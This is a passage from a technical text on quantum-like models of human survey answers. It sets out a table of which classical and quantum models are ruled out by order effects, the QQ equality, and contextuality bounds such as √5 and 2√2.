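Answers that people form when asked need not be quantum-like either, as the ten-sided object demonstrates. A single ring with S between 2 and √5 would therefore be weak evidence for a vector model. A more convincing pattern would be a series of different rings in which S came close to √5 but never exceeded it. Nothing about random errors would limit S to √5, because S keeps rising with ε until it reaches 2.5 when ε is one half.

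### What each result would exclude

The table applies only if sampling error cannot explain the result and the population is the same in every context. The rows about S also require the shared answers to be the same events. "Undisturbed types" are fixed types whose answers the questions do not change.

| Result | Models it excludes | Models that can still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Order effect between two questions | Undisturbed types | Projection models, if they also meet the QQ equality; classical models in which answering changes the respondent |
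| Order effect, but the QQ equality holds | Undisturbed types; repetition or anchoring models with a stronger influence in one order | Projection models; classical models with equal influence in both orders |
| QQ equality fails | Undisturbed types; all models with only projections | More general instruments, classical or quantum |
| Order effect, but everyone repeats an earlier answer | Undisturbed types; projection and POVM models without memory | Models with memory; more general instruments |
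| S up to 2, consistent marginals | Neither undisturbed types nor vector models | Both |
| S above 2 and up to √5, consistent marginals | Undisturbed types | Vector models, if the five frequencies also fit; classical models in which questions change or create answers |
| S above √5, consistent marginals | Undisturbed types; vector models with sharp answers | Classical models in which questions change or create answers; quantum models with unsharp answers |
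| Marginals shift, and the sum of the smaller values is at most 2 | Undisturbed types; vector models that give a shared answer the same probability in both questions | Fixed types, with each influence in one direction only |
| Marginals shift, and the sum of the smaller values is above 2 | The same models, and those in which each influence runs in one direction only | Classical models with influences in both directions |
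| C above 2 and up to 2√2, consistent marginals | Classical parallel models | Quantum parallel models, if the four correlations also fit; classical sequential models |
| C above 2√2, consistent marginals | Classical and quantum parallel models | Classical sequential models |
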